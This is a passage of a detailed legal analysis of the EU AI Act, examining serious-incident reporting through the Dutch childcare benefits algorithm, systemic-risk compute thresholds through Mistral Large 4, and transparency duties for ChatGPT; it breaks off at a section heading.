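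## Reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems: the Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check for errors and fraud. About 583,000 households received the benefit, according to a 2020 investigation by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The model gave each claim a risk score, and people without Dutch citizenship got higher scores. The AI Act did not exist then, so nobody had a duty to report this under it. The case is still a useful test of Article 73, which requires providers to report serious incidents with high-risk systems, because the harm was severe and took years to come to light.

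### What the model did and how it came out

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a system that scored claims by their risk of being inaccurate. An official reviewed high-scoring claims by hand but could not see why the model had flagged them. One input was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", according to DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021).

The Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). Most came from low-income families, and ethnic minorities were disproportionately affected. *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* describes Leysner, a mother and social work student who received a bill for more than €100,000. The scandal took up nine years of her life, and she suffered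 depression and burnout.

These figures cover the whole scandal and don't measure how many families the model itself harmed. Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) calls the model a small but important and neglected part of the scandal. The model selected people for checks, but the huge debts came largely from a strict recovery practice, under which a minor error could cost a family its entire benefit.

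The tax authority itself had made nationality an indicator, so some of its staff must have known from the start. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens dates the indicator's use from at least March 2016 to October 2018. In March 2017 an internal legal adviser warned that the agency had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but her memo was about the handling of fraud cases, not the model. The public learned of the algorithm in 2019.

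On 17 July 2020 the data protection authority published its finding that the agency's use of nationality data had been unlawful and discriminatory. The state secretary for finance accepted the authority's conclusions, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). In December 2020, a parliamentary committee that had questioned ministers and officials under oath called the treatment of parents an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned a month later. In late 2021 the finance minister received a fine of €2.75 million. The fine also covered data on dual nationality, which the agency should have deleted in January 2014 but kept until June 2020, according to the Dutch IT magazine Computable.

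### The four harms in Article 3(49)

If the tax authority launched the same model in 2028, it would be high-risk, because Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. The tax authority would be both the model's provider and its deployer.

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how the Commission would interpret these harms.

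| Harm in Article 3(49) | Interpretation in the draft | The Dutch model |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Death, or serious harm to health | Includes psychological illness that keeps someone from significant life activities | Depression and burnout might qualify |
| (b) Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | For example, losing a power substation that takes years to replace | None |
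| (c) Infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights | Only significant interference with rights on a large scale | The clearest match: discrimination by nationality |
| (d) Serious harm to property or the environment | For property, mainly damage that makes a thing unusable | Doubtful for a wrongful debt |

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template that September and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but apparently none exists yet. The Commission's overview of the Act, updated after the 2026 amendment, lists the main guidance issued so far and includes nothing on Article 73. The draft is visibly unfinished, as a sentence on when providers should contact notified bodies breaks off at a colon.

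The Act uses the word "serious" for every harm except death and infringements of fundamental rights. The European Commission adds the condition that these infringements be large-scale, because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that call for no action. The condition is sensible but has little basis in the text. An asylum system that unlawfully deprived one person of protection would not meet it, however grave the consequences. A court could well decide that such a case is reportable.

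The Dutch model easily meets the condition of scale, but it may not fit the draft's other terms. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or as the provider has stated. Neither description may cover a model that raises foreigners' scores because its designers made nationality an indicator. Yet the draft's examples include a lending model that uses postcodes and so rejects applicants from minority neighbourhoods. The examples are the better guide, because it would make no sense to require reports of accidental discrimination but not of deliberate discrimination.

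### "Directly or indirectly"

The draft uses the legal "but for" test, under which an incident causes a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. This holds even if a human decision comes between the incident and the harm. For example, if software misreads a scan and a doctor therefore gives the wrong treatment, the software has indirectly harmed the patient.

The Dutch model caused the discrimination directly, because the higher score was itself the unequal treatment. It could only have caused the debts indirectly, since an official decided to stop or reclaim the benefit. The agency would have to ask whether that official would have looked at the family's file without the score. Some families came under suspicion in other ways, so their debts may have no link to the model. Leysner's illness is even harder to link to the model, because her mother's cancer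 diagnosis contributed to it along with the tax bill. But the test does not require a single cause, so it would be met if the model led to the bill and she would probably have stayed well without the bill.

The draft excludes harm that results from wrong and unexpected use. That exclusion would not apply to an agency whose officials simply trusted the scores, because providers have to anticipate automation bias.

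The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME, 2025), a lobby group for banks, rejected the draft's examples of indirect causation and objected to combining them with the standard of "likely to be causal". The concern is understandable, because almost any refused loan involved a score at some point. But Article 3(49) contains the word "indirectly", so guidance cannot remove it. Without that word, hardly any system that advises a human would cause a reportable incident.

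### Who reports, and by when

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred. Providers of systems that the AI Office supervises report to that office instead, and developers of the most capable models have a separate reporting duty.

Read literally, Article 73(1) would not apply to the tax authority, because it covers systems "placed on the Union market" and a public body that builds a model for its own use only puts it into service. Article 73(9) mentions both placing on the market and putting into service, which suggests that the legislators did not intend to exclude systems built in-house.

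The agency would have a duty to report as a deployer anyway. Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not reply within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties under Article 73.

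The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Article 73 also sets final deadlines, counted from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

| Type of serious incident | Outer limit |
|---|---|
| General rule | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
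| Widespread infringement | 2 days |

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the reporting period starts when the provider is aware of the incident and a causal link to the AI system is likely. This interpretation fits the definition of a serious incident, which covers an event only if the system led to the harm. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link.

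A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. One form affects residents of at least two countries other than the one where the breach originated or the company responsible is based. In another, the same operator breaks the law in the same way in at least three countries at once. The Dutch model harmed people living in the Netherlands, so the limit would have been 15 days. A recruitment tool that discriminated in the same way in Belgium, France and Spain would have to be reported within two days, the shortest deadline in the article, even though discrimination is one of the slowest harms to show.

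A provider that needs more time may send an incomplete report and complete it later. According to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, the Commission's template has five sections, beginning with administrative details and data on the system.

### The investigation and the authority's response

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system during the investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft extends this requirement to software updates, changed settings, overwritten training data and edited logs.

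The obvious correction would be for the tax authority to remove nationality from the model. It would have to tell the market surveillance authority first, but it would not need permission, so it could report and change the model on the same day. It should also keep a copy of the old version. A self-learning model needs particular care because the next round of training could unintentionally erase the evidence.

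The market surveillance authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures, which can include withdrawing or recalling a dangerous system. It must notify the European Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, it must also inform the bodies that protect those rights, such as equality and data protection authorities. Under the 2026 amendment, these bodies get the AI Act documentation they need from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the provider or deployer if necessary. They can still request it directly from the provider or deployer where other laws give them that power.

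A seven-day deadline helps only if the authority has enough staff. Computable reported that the Dutch data protection authority had planned to announce a sanction in the autumn of 2020 but lacked the staff to do so. The fine came about a year late. Article 73 also does not require anyone to tell the people affected, so a parent could keep repaying a wrongful debt while the agency and the authorities discussed the model behind it.

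### Where other laws already require reports

Article 73 limits the reporting duty for providers that already report incidents under comparable EU laws. Under the AI Act, providers of medical devices have to report only infringements of fundamental rights. If Oxipit's ChestLink, which reads chest X-rays, cleared an image that showed a tumour, the company would report the harm to the patient under the medical device rules. If ChestLink missed tumours far more often in women than in men, Oxipit might also have to report discrimination under the AI Act.

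The same limit applies to systems in Annex III if their providers are subject to "equivalent" reporting obligations. The European Commission counts the rules on cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and digital resilience in finance as equivalent. The cybersecurity directive NIS2, for example, requires a warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. A bank that already reports computer failures under the financial rules would then report only matters such as a discriminatory credit score under Article 73.

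The draft is inconsistent about infrastructure. One passage limits AI Act reports for power, water and traffic systems to those about fundamental rights, but another says that a provider should also treat a severe, irreversible disruption reported under NIS2 as a serious incident under the AI Act. The article's wording supports the full reporting duty in some of these cases, because the exemption depends on the provider being subject to the other law. A software company that sells a control system to a power grid may not be subject to it, even if the grid operator is.

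The gap is more worrying in public administration. The draft extends the reduced duty to central government bodies that must report under NIS2 or the directive on critical entities. Those laws cover disrupted services, and the Dutch model ran without interruption. The agency would therefore not have to report a parent's serious illness under them, and under the AI Act it would have to report only the discrimination. A national authority could close this gap by treating two reporting duties as equivalent only when they cover the same harm.

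Makers of AI in other products, such as lifts and toys, may have to report the same event under both the AI Act and the product's own safety law. The European Commission has promised to explain how these duties fit together. Its draft still lists machinery among these products, although a later amendment, in 2026, ended the AI Act's direct regulation of machinery.

### When a provider becomes aware of discrimination

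Article 73 does not define "becomes aware", and neither does the draft. A manufacturer can usually name the day it found out that a lift had fallen, but discrimination is harder to date because each rejected claim may look ordinary on its own, and the pattern appears only when someone compares groups. For the Dutch model, the date of awareness could vary by more than four years, depending on how the term is interpreted.

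| Possible moment of awareness | What had happened | Latest day to report |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | The agency was using nationality as an indicator | Mid-April 2016 |
| October 2018 | The agency had stopped using it | Mid-November 2018 |
| 17 July 2020 | The data protection authority published its findings | 1 August 2020 |

March 2016 is the most convincing date for the report. The people responsible for the model knew then that it scored claims by nationality, and any competent lawyer would have recognised probable discrimination. The agency could argue for July 2020, because until then it did not know that its practice was illegal. But a report at that point would only have repeated what the authorities had just published, and the article requires a provider to report once a causal link is reasonably likely, without waiting for proof.

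Most cases will be less clear. Suppose the agency had used postcodes instead of nationality, and received 20,000 new claims a month, 2,000 of them from people without Dutch citizenship. The model flags 6% of their claims and 5% of the others. After one month, the gap has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points, so it could be due to chance. After six months at the same rates, the margin is about 0.4 points and the gap is almost certainly real. No particular event marks the day the agency became aware. Even a real gap may have a lawful explanation, such as more errors in claims from people new to the Dutch system.

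Older reporting laws deal with this better. European data protection authorities consider a company aware of a data breach once it is reasonably certain that one has occurred, and allow a short investigation first. EU guidance on medical devices dates awareness from the day the first employee receives information about a potentially reportable incident. The Commission drew on that guidance to define serious harm to health but left out its definition of awareness.

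Device manufacturers must also report statistically significant increases in less serious incidents, using a method they set out beforehand. The AI Act has no such rule, though one would work well for discrimination. For example, a provider could decide in advance to open an investigation whenever the gap between two groups exceeds its margin of error for two months in a row. The 15-day reporting period would then start no later than when the investigation found no lawful explanation for the gap.

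The wording "becomes aware" also gives providers a reason not to look for incidents. The duty to monitor systems after sale limits this, because a provider that collects no performance data breaches it. But the provider could still deny knowing of any incident it had to report.

### Under-reporting and duplicate reports

Industry mostly fears too much reporting. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many have criticised the definition of "serious incident" for using terms the Act leaves vague or undefined. AFME argues that employment, anti-discrimination and data protection law may already cover the same situations, and warns against changing those laws indirectly through guidance.

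This argument does not distinguish between laws that prohibit harm and laws that require someone to report it. Anti-discrimination law prohibits an employer from unfairly rejecting women, but it does not generally require the employer to report itself. The GDPR's duty to notify authorities of breaches covers security failures, such as leaked or lost data. It would not have covered the tax authority's scoring, which used data the agency held securely. For discrimination, Article 73 therefore mostly adds a report where none existed. Duplicate reports do burden makers of lifts, toys and similar products, and a shared form would help them.

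Under-reporting is the more serious problem. A provider that reports an infringement of fundamental rights comes close to admitting that it broke the law, and may face a fine or claims for damages. Reporting has been poor even for medical devices, where the harm is physical. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the federal regulator. Hospitals had no legal duty to report at the time, so a mandatory system should do better. But those problems were also far easier to notice than a skewed risk score.

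The penalties for failing to report a serious incident are weaker than those for breaching most other duties. Article 99(4), which sets EU-wide maximum fines, covers deployers' duties under Article 26 but not providers' duty to report under Article 73. Each member state therefore decides how to punish a provider that fails to report, and whether public bodies can be fined at all. In 2026, the European Union changed this only for systems the AI Office supervises, where the Office can fine providers for breaking any applicable rule.

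Outsiders have found many of these cases so far. Algorithms that public agencies in Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia use to detect benefit fraud appear to flag certain groups disproportionately, according to local NGOs and a 2023 investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, cited in The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?*. In August 2025, the Dutch data protection authority was still pressing the tax administration to plan checks of its automated selection tools (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025). The high-risk rules may not apply to such older tools until August 2030, the deadline for public authorities.

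## Which models count as posing systemic risk: Mistral Large 4

Mistral Large 4 is a general-purpose AI model with about a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. The Paris company Mistral opened a public preview on 6 October 2026 and released the parameters, also called weights, for anyone to download on 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Customers use the model for coding, finance, cyber defence and many other tasks, so the AI Act can't classify it by its purpose, as it does a hiring tool or a credit-scoring system. Its classification depends mainly on how much computation Mistral used to train it. Mistral has apparently not published that figure, and estimates based on what it has published fall on both sides of the threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk.

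### The two compute thresholds

The lower threshold separates general-purpose models from the rest. Article 3(63) defines them in words only, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a number. The Commission normally considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions and multiplications, and if it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, reports that the Commission first proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure because the smallest models among its original examples came from non-commercial researchers.

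The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only an indication of whether a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, while an unusually capable model trained with less than 10^23 could be. Large 4 clearly qualifies, since it writes text and code and its training must have taken far more than 10^23 FLOP. Mistral therefore has at least the documentation and copyright duties of a model provider, subject to any exemption for open models.

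Article 51 sets the higher threshold. A general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. A model is presumed to have these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP (Article 51(2)). Providers of systemic-risk models must also test them for dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks they find, among other duties.

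Under Article 52(1), a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 FLOP threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve computing capacity long in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins. If Mistral's plans for Large 4 exceeded the threshold, its notification was due at least two months before the launch. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its compute in case the total rises.

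### Estimating the training compute

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This gives a simple estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses per token, and D is the number of training tokens. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from 2024 with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold.

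Large 4 is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many parts, called experts, only a few of which process each token. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, reports that Large 4 sends each token through 4 of its 128 experts and one shared expert. This saves a lot of computation. A model that uses 40 billion parameters per token and trains on 15 trillion tokens needs only 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the threshold, whatever its total size. The Commission's version of the formula uses total parameters, but it applies only to dense models. For other models, the Commission multiplies the number of passes through the model by the number of operations in each pass, and experts that a token skips add no operations.

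Mistral says Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters. Other reports give 52 billion, which according to Maier includes the layers that convert text into numbers and back. With 49 billion active parameters, training reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 34 trillion tokens.

A second way to estimate the total is from the hardware. The Commission lets providers multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Mistral says it used 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs, and Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’*, reports that training took roughly two months. The peak speed of these chips is about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At full speed for 60 days, they would perform 4.9 × 10^25 operations, but no real training run gets close to that. The table shows the share of peak speed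 implied by different amounts of training data.

| Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Implied share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 4.4 × 10^24 | 9% |
| 25 trillion | 7.4 × 10^24 | 15% |
| 34 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 | 20% |
| 50 trillion | 1.5 × 10^25 | 30% |

Two models in the Commission's worked examples trained on 36 trillion tokens, so Large 4 could realistically be above the threshold. To stay below it, the cluster would have had to run at less than a fifth of its peak speed for two months, which would be rather inefficient. But mixtures of experts tend to use chips less efficiently than dense models, and "roughly two months" may include interruptions. Large 4 is somewhat more likely to be above the threshold than below it, but the published figures aren't enough to be sure.

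Mistral's classification of its previous flagship, Large 3, however, suggests that Large 4 does not count as posing systemic risk. Mistral's public register lists Large 3 as a "General Purpose AI Model", with no mention of systemic risk. Large 3 uses 41 billion parameters per token, so Large 4 would have needed only about 20% more compute for the same training data.

### What else counts towards the total

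The 10^25 threshold applies to cumulative compute, not just the main training run. Under recital 111, this includes all activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. If a developer has a model write 100 practice answers and trains on the best 10, the developer must count the compute used to generate all 100, unless the data are publicly accessible.

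The European Commission excludes compute that does not directly improve the model, such as compute used for safety tests and for failed experiments that only informed the researchers. It also excludes the training of auxiliary models, including the "reward models" that grade another model's answers.

These additions could determine whether a model near the threshold exceeds it. Suppose Mistral trained Large 4 on 25 trillion tokens, using 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If a model of the same size had also generated 10 trillion tokens of private training data, that would add about 1 × 10^24 FLOP, since generating a token takes two operations per parameter and training on one takes six. Another 2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its successful attempts at tasks, would bring the total to 1.04 × 10^25.

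Mistral continued training after the preview and credits three more weeks of reinforcement learning with raising the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, from 28% to 41%. The Commission considers all later development by the same provider part of the same model, so this training adds to the model's total training compute. A model could therefore cross the compute threshold months after its release, and the two-week notification period would begin then at the latest.

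The Commission accepts estimates within a margin of 30%, so a developer could estimate 8 × 10^24 in good faith for a model that actually took 1.04 × 10^25. Some tolerance is unavoidable when the estimate has to come before training, but it makes the 10^25 threshold less exact.

### Rebuttal and designation

A provider above the threshold can argue in its notification that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. Mistral would have a reasonable argument, because a model in the middle of the field does not obviously match "the most advanced models". Maier reports that the released model came tenth of 23 in one comparison on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, and behind the leading Chinese open models.

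Its results in cybersecurity weaken that argument. Mistral advertises that Large 4 ranks among the world's top five models on the same tester's cybersecurity index, and recital 110 lists offensive cyber capabilities as a source of systemic risk. The ranking partly reflects other companies' safeguards, since several closed models score near zero on one of the index's tests because they refuse the task. But those refusals don't reduce the risk from a model that performs the task on request.

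Mistral could not get an exemption by pointing to its safeguards either. It reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, but the European Commission regards safeguards as part of the provider's duty to reduce the risk, not as evidence that there is none. The provider has to supply the evidence for an exemption, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. How far the model exceeds the compute threshold also matters, so an exemption would be much easier to defend at 1.1 × 10^25 floating-point operations than at 4 × 10^25.

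The standard of comparison, "the most advanced models", rises as the technology improves. A capability that was exceptional in 2024 may be ordinary by 2027, and the Commission explicitly rejects a fixed level of capability. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) criticises the Act for turning systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category. The criticism is fair for models close to the boundary of that category. Article 52 also gives only designated models a regular way to have their status reviewed. A provider that notified the Commission in 2025 has no equally clear way to end its model's classification once the model has fallen far behind the most advanced ones.

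If Large 4 was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, the Commission could still designate it, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists seven criteria: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, test results and autonomy, reach in the internal market, and the number of registered users. Wide reach is presumed when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Counting registered users works for models that customers use through an account, but a company that downloads Large 4 and runs it on its own servers may never appear in Mistral's figures.

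After designation, the duties apply from the moment the Commission informs the provider. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give new reasons. If a provider exceeded the threshold and failed to notify the Commission, its duties date from the moment it met the condition, and the Commission can fine it.

### What releasing the weights exempts

The Act exempts free and open-source models from the requirements to provide technical documentation and appoint an EU representative, unless they pose systemic risk. Publishing a model's weights makes it easier to inspect but does not make its dangerous capabilities safer.

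Mistral Large 4 probably does not qualify for the open-source exemption, even if it is below the systemic-risk threshold. The exemption requires a licence that lets anyone freely access, use, modify and redistribute the model. Mistral's licence allows commercial use, but according to Maier, a company that wants to offer the model as a service needs a separate commercial licence. The European Commission says a model is disqualified if its licence requires separate commercial licences for specific uses, limits the number of users or bans commercial use. The Commission allows proportionate safety restrictions and optional paid support.

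Mistral therefore has to write the documentation either way. A model under a fully free licence would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data, because the weights reveal little about where the data came from.

### Companies that modify the model

Anyone who downloads Large 4 can train it further, and the Act does not specify when this makes them the provider of a new model. The Commission considers them one if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is further training that uses one third of the compute used to train the original model.

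Few companies will reach that level. Suppose Mistral used 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train Large 4, and a bank trains the model on another 10 billion tokens of financial text. The bank would use about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.03% of the original compute. To become a provider, it would need to train on about 10 trillion tokens. Its duties would then cover only its own changes, such as documenting the data it added. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission would presume that the modified one does too, and the bank would have to notify the Commission.

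If the modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original compute, the limit is instead one third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and one third of 10^23 FLOP for all others. Training Large 4 on only about 110 billion tokens would reach the second limit. If a provider does not disclose its compute, some customers could therefore become providers much sooner, although the published hardware details should usually be enough for an estimate.

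The one-third rule leaves a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. If another company added 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training to a model trained with 9 × 10^24, the total would exceed 10^25, but the addition would be less than a third of the original compute. Under the one-third rule, the company would not be a provider, and Mistral would not be responsible for the added training. The Commission would have to rely on its broader test of significant change.

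The rule works least well when someone removes a model's safeguards. Maier points out that anyone can train away a model's refusals once the weights are public. That takes very little compute, far below the one-third threshold, so the rule doesn't identify companies that make a model dangerous this way, only those that substantially extend it.

### The dispute over compute as a measure

The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability. One of its examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters that was trained with 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the general-purpose threshold. Another model has only 600 million parameters and is probably less capable, but it exceeds the threshold at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on about eleven times as much text.

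Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, makes the problem worse. The small model acquires part of the large one's ability, but the Commission does not count the compute that went into training the large model. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10^25 FLOP on training a model with 400 billion active parameters and uses it to generate a trillion tokens. The developer then trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including that trillion. Generating the trillion tokens takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP and training the small model takes 1.2 × 10^24, so the small model's total is only a fifth of the threshold. But if the Commission counted the large model's training compute in full, every small model distilled from that model would exceed the threshold, however limited its abilities.

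Reinforcement learning counts toward the threshold, but a given amount of it can change a model's abilities more than the same amount of ordinary training. If Mistral used all the same GPUs at the same speed for its three extra weeks, it added about a third to the total. The actual increase was probably smaller, because the preview ran on the same infrastructure. The compute a model uses to answer doesn't count, so the highest of Large 4's three reasoning modes can use more compute on hard problems without bringing the model closer to the threshold.

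Better methods let developers build capable models with less compute, so more of these models stay below a fixed threshold, while cheaper chips and larger budgets push ordinary models above it. The website Tech Jacks Solutions reported 12 models above the threshold in April 2026, with Mistral among the developers, and more than 30 in May. It attributed both figures to the research group Epoch AI. An increase that large in one month is unlikely, so the two counts probably used different criteria. Any outside count also depends on estimates, because companies like Mistral don't publish how much compute they use for training.

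A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will use before training begins, whereas capability tests have to wait until the model exists, which is too late to supervise its development. Compute is also easy to estimate and hard to influence by choosing favourable tests. These are good reasons to use compute to decide who must notify the Commission, but weaker reasons to let it decide who has the duties, which is why rebuttal and designation matter. The system works only if the Commission is willing to designate capable models below the compute threshold and exempt unremarkable ones above it from the duties.

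Article 51(3) allows the Commission to change the threshold through delegated acts and to add benchmarks or other indicators as technology advances. It had done neither when it issued its guidelines in July 2025, and the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP. Raising it tenfold would free Mistral from the presumption, since its GPUs could not have performed 10^26 operations in two months. It would also exclude more distilled models, so a higher threshold would make sense only with a test of capability.

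### Models kept inside a company

Most of these duties are written for companies that will place their models on the market. Article 3 defines a provider as someone who does so, and a company that only uses a model internally does not supply it to anyone. But the European Commission, following the exemption in recital 97, treats internal use as placing on the market if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU.

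A model that an insurer built to decide claims would be covered even if no customer ever had access to it. An unreleased model that writes the software for a public chatbot, or the training data for a smaller commercial model, is a harder case. A court could well call that work essential to the product. The developer would reply that the work is research, and that Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. If all the work took place in California, the developer could add that only the finished product had reached the EU.

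Once a company plans to release a model, its duties also cover the period before release. The Commission dates a model's life from the start of its main training run and expects the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout that life. The Code of Practice takes the same approach in its safety chapter, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A company that uses a model internally for a year before selling it should therefore manage the risks during that year as well. If it never intends to sell the model, it can argue that it has no such duties, even if its employees use the model in the same way.

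Under Recital 97, the duties for models with systemic risk would apply even then. But a recital cannot create a duty that the articles lack, and the articles place these duties on providers. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that the internal model served a commercial product.

A model kept internal can still be dangerous, since thieves could steal its weights and it could cause harm while employees use it. Yet a company that withheld a model because it seemed too dangerous would have the best argument that the EU's rules for dangerous models did not apply. The Commission could bring some internal models under the rules by stating in its guidelines that using a model to build commercial models counts as essential to a product. Covering a model that serves only research would probably require legislators to change the definition of a provider.

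## Transparency duties: ChatGPT

OpenAI has two sets of disclosure duties because it provides both ChatGPT and the models underneath it. Article 50 covers what users and the public must be able to find out about ChatGPT and the content it generates, while Article 53 covers what OpenAI must disclose about the models. Some Article 50 duties fall on businesses that use ChatGPT, not on OpenAI.

| Disclosure under Article 50 | Who must make it | Main exceptions |
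|---|---|---|
| People are dealing with an AI | OpenAI | Cases where this is obvious |
| Machine-readable marks in generated content | OpenAI | Minor edits to a user's own material |
| Label on deepfakes | The business that makes them | Lighter rules for evident art, fiction and satire |
| Label on published text about matters of public interest | The business that publishes it | Human review combined with editorial responsibility |

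The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain who counts as a provider or a deployer. A business whose staff write with ChatGPT is a deployer. If it builds a customer service chatbot on an OpenAI model and launches it under its own name, it becomes the provider of that chatbot and must supply the notice and the marks itself. A company that hires an advertising agency, and has no say in whether the agency uses AI, is neither a provider nor a deployer.

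Private individuals don't have to label anything, even a deepfake they post on social media. OpenAI must still mark the file in a machine-readable format, so for much of what circulates online this mark is the only disclosure the Act requires.

### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

OpenAI must design ChatGPT so that people learn they are dealing with an AI by the time they first use it. The Commission considers one prominent notice before the first conversation usually enough, but not a line in the terms of use or the word "assistant", which could describe a person. It expects reminders where users may become emotionally attached or are seeking financial or health advice. OpenAI must also make sure that ChatGPT answers truthfully when asked whether it is an AI.

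Article 50(1) requires no notice where it is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission limits this exception to cases with almost no doubt, and rules it out for systems open to a general public that includes children and people who know little about AI. On its reading, a coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a public chatbot does not. This is stricter than the article's wording, and a court might well find that ChatGPT qualifies, since most people who open it know what it is. OpenAI has little reason to bring that case, because a notice costs almost nothing.

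The notice is harder to deliver when ChatGPT acts as an agent, for example by emailing a restaurant to book a table. The restaurant's staff never opened ChatGPT, so the email itself must disclose that an AI sent it. The Commission also wants agents to disclose whom they are acting for. This would help the restaurant, but its legal basis is weak, because Article 50(1) only requires that people know they are interacting with an AI system.

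### Deepfakes, art and edited text

Suppose a regional newspaper uses ChatGPT to illustrate articles. Article 3(60) defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. A realistic picture of the mayor accepting a bribe is plainly a deepfake. The European Commission extends the definition to things that could plausibly exist, so a realistic crowd of invented residents would need a label too. This reading helps prevent deception but stretches the word "existing". A picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower, one of the Commission's examples, needs no label because it wouldn't mislead anyone.

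If the newspaper runs an obviously satirical image of the mayor, it must still disclose the use of AI, but without spoiling the joke, for example in a note beside the picture. If a film's actors have been digitally made to look younger, the disclosure could go in the credits. When a work is both creative and informative, the Commission applies the normal rule, so a documentary maker can't easily avoid a clear label by calling the film art.

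A published summary of a council decision written by ChatGPT needs a label unless someone has reviewed it and a person or company holds editorial responsibility. The reviewer must check the facts, not just correct the grammar. The exception no longer applies if the editor has ChatGPT substantially rewrite the text after approving it. The rule doesn't cover fantasy novels or ordinary product descriptions, because they don't inform the public on matters of public interest. It also doesn't cover a news summary that ChatGPT writes for a single user, because nobody publishes it.

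Newspapers that check their articles will rarely need the label, so a missing label doesn't mean that a person wrote the text. The exception for reviewed text is also hard to police. Under the code of practice on marking and labelling, publishers without existing editorial procedures should describe how they organise their reviews, but they aren't asked to record the review of each article.

### How the marks work

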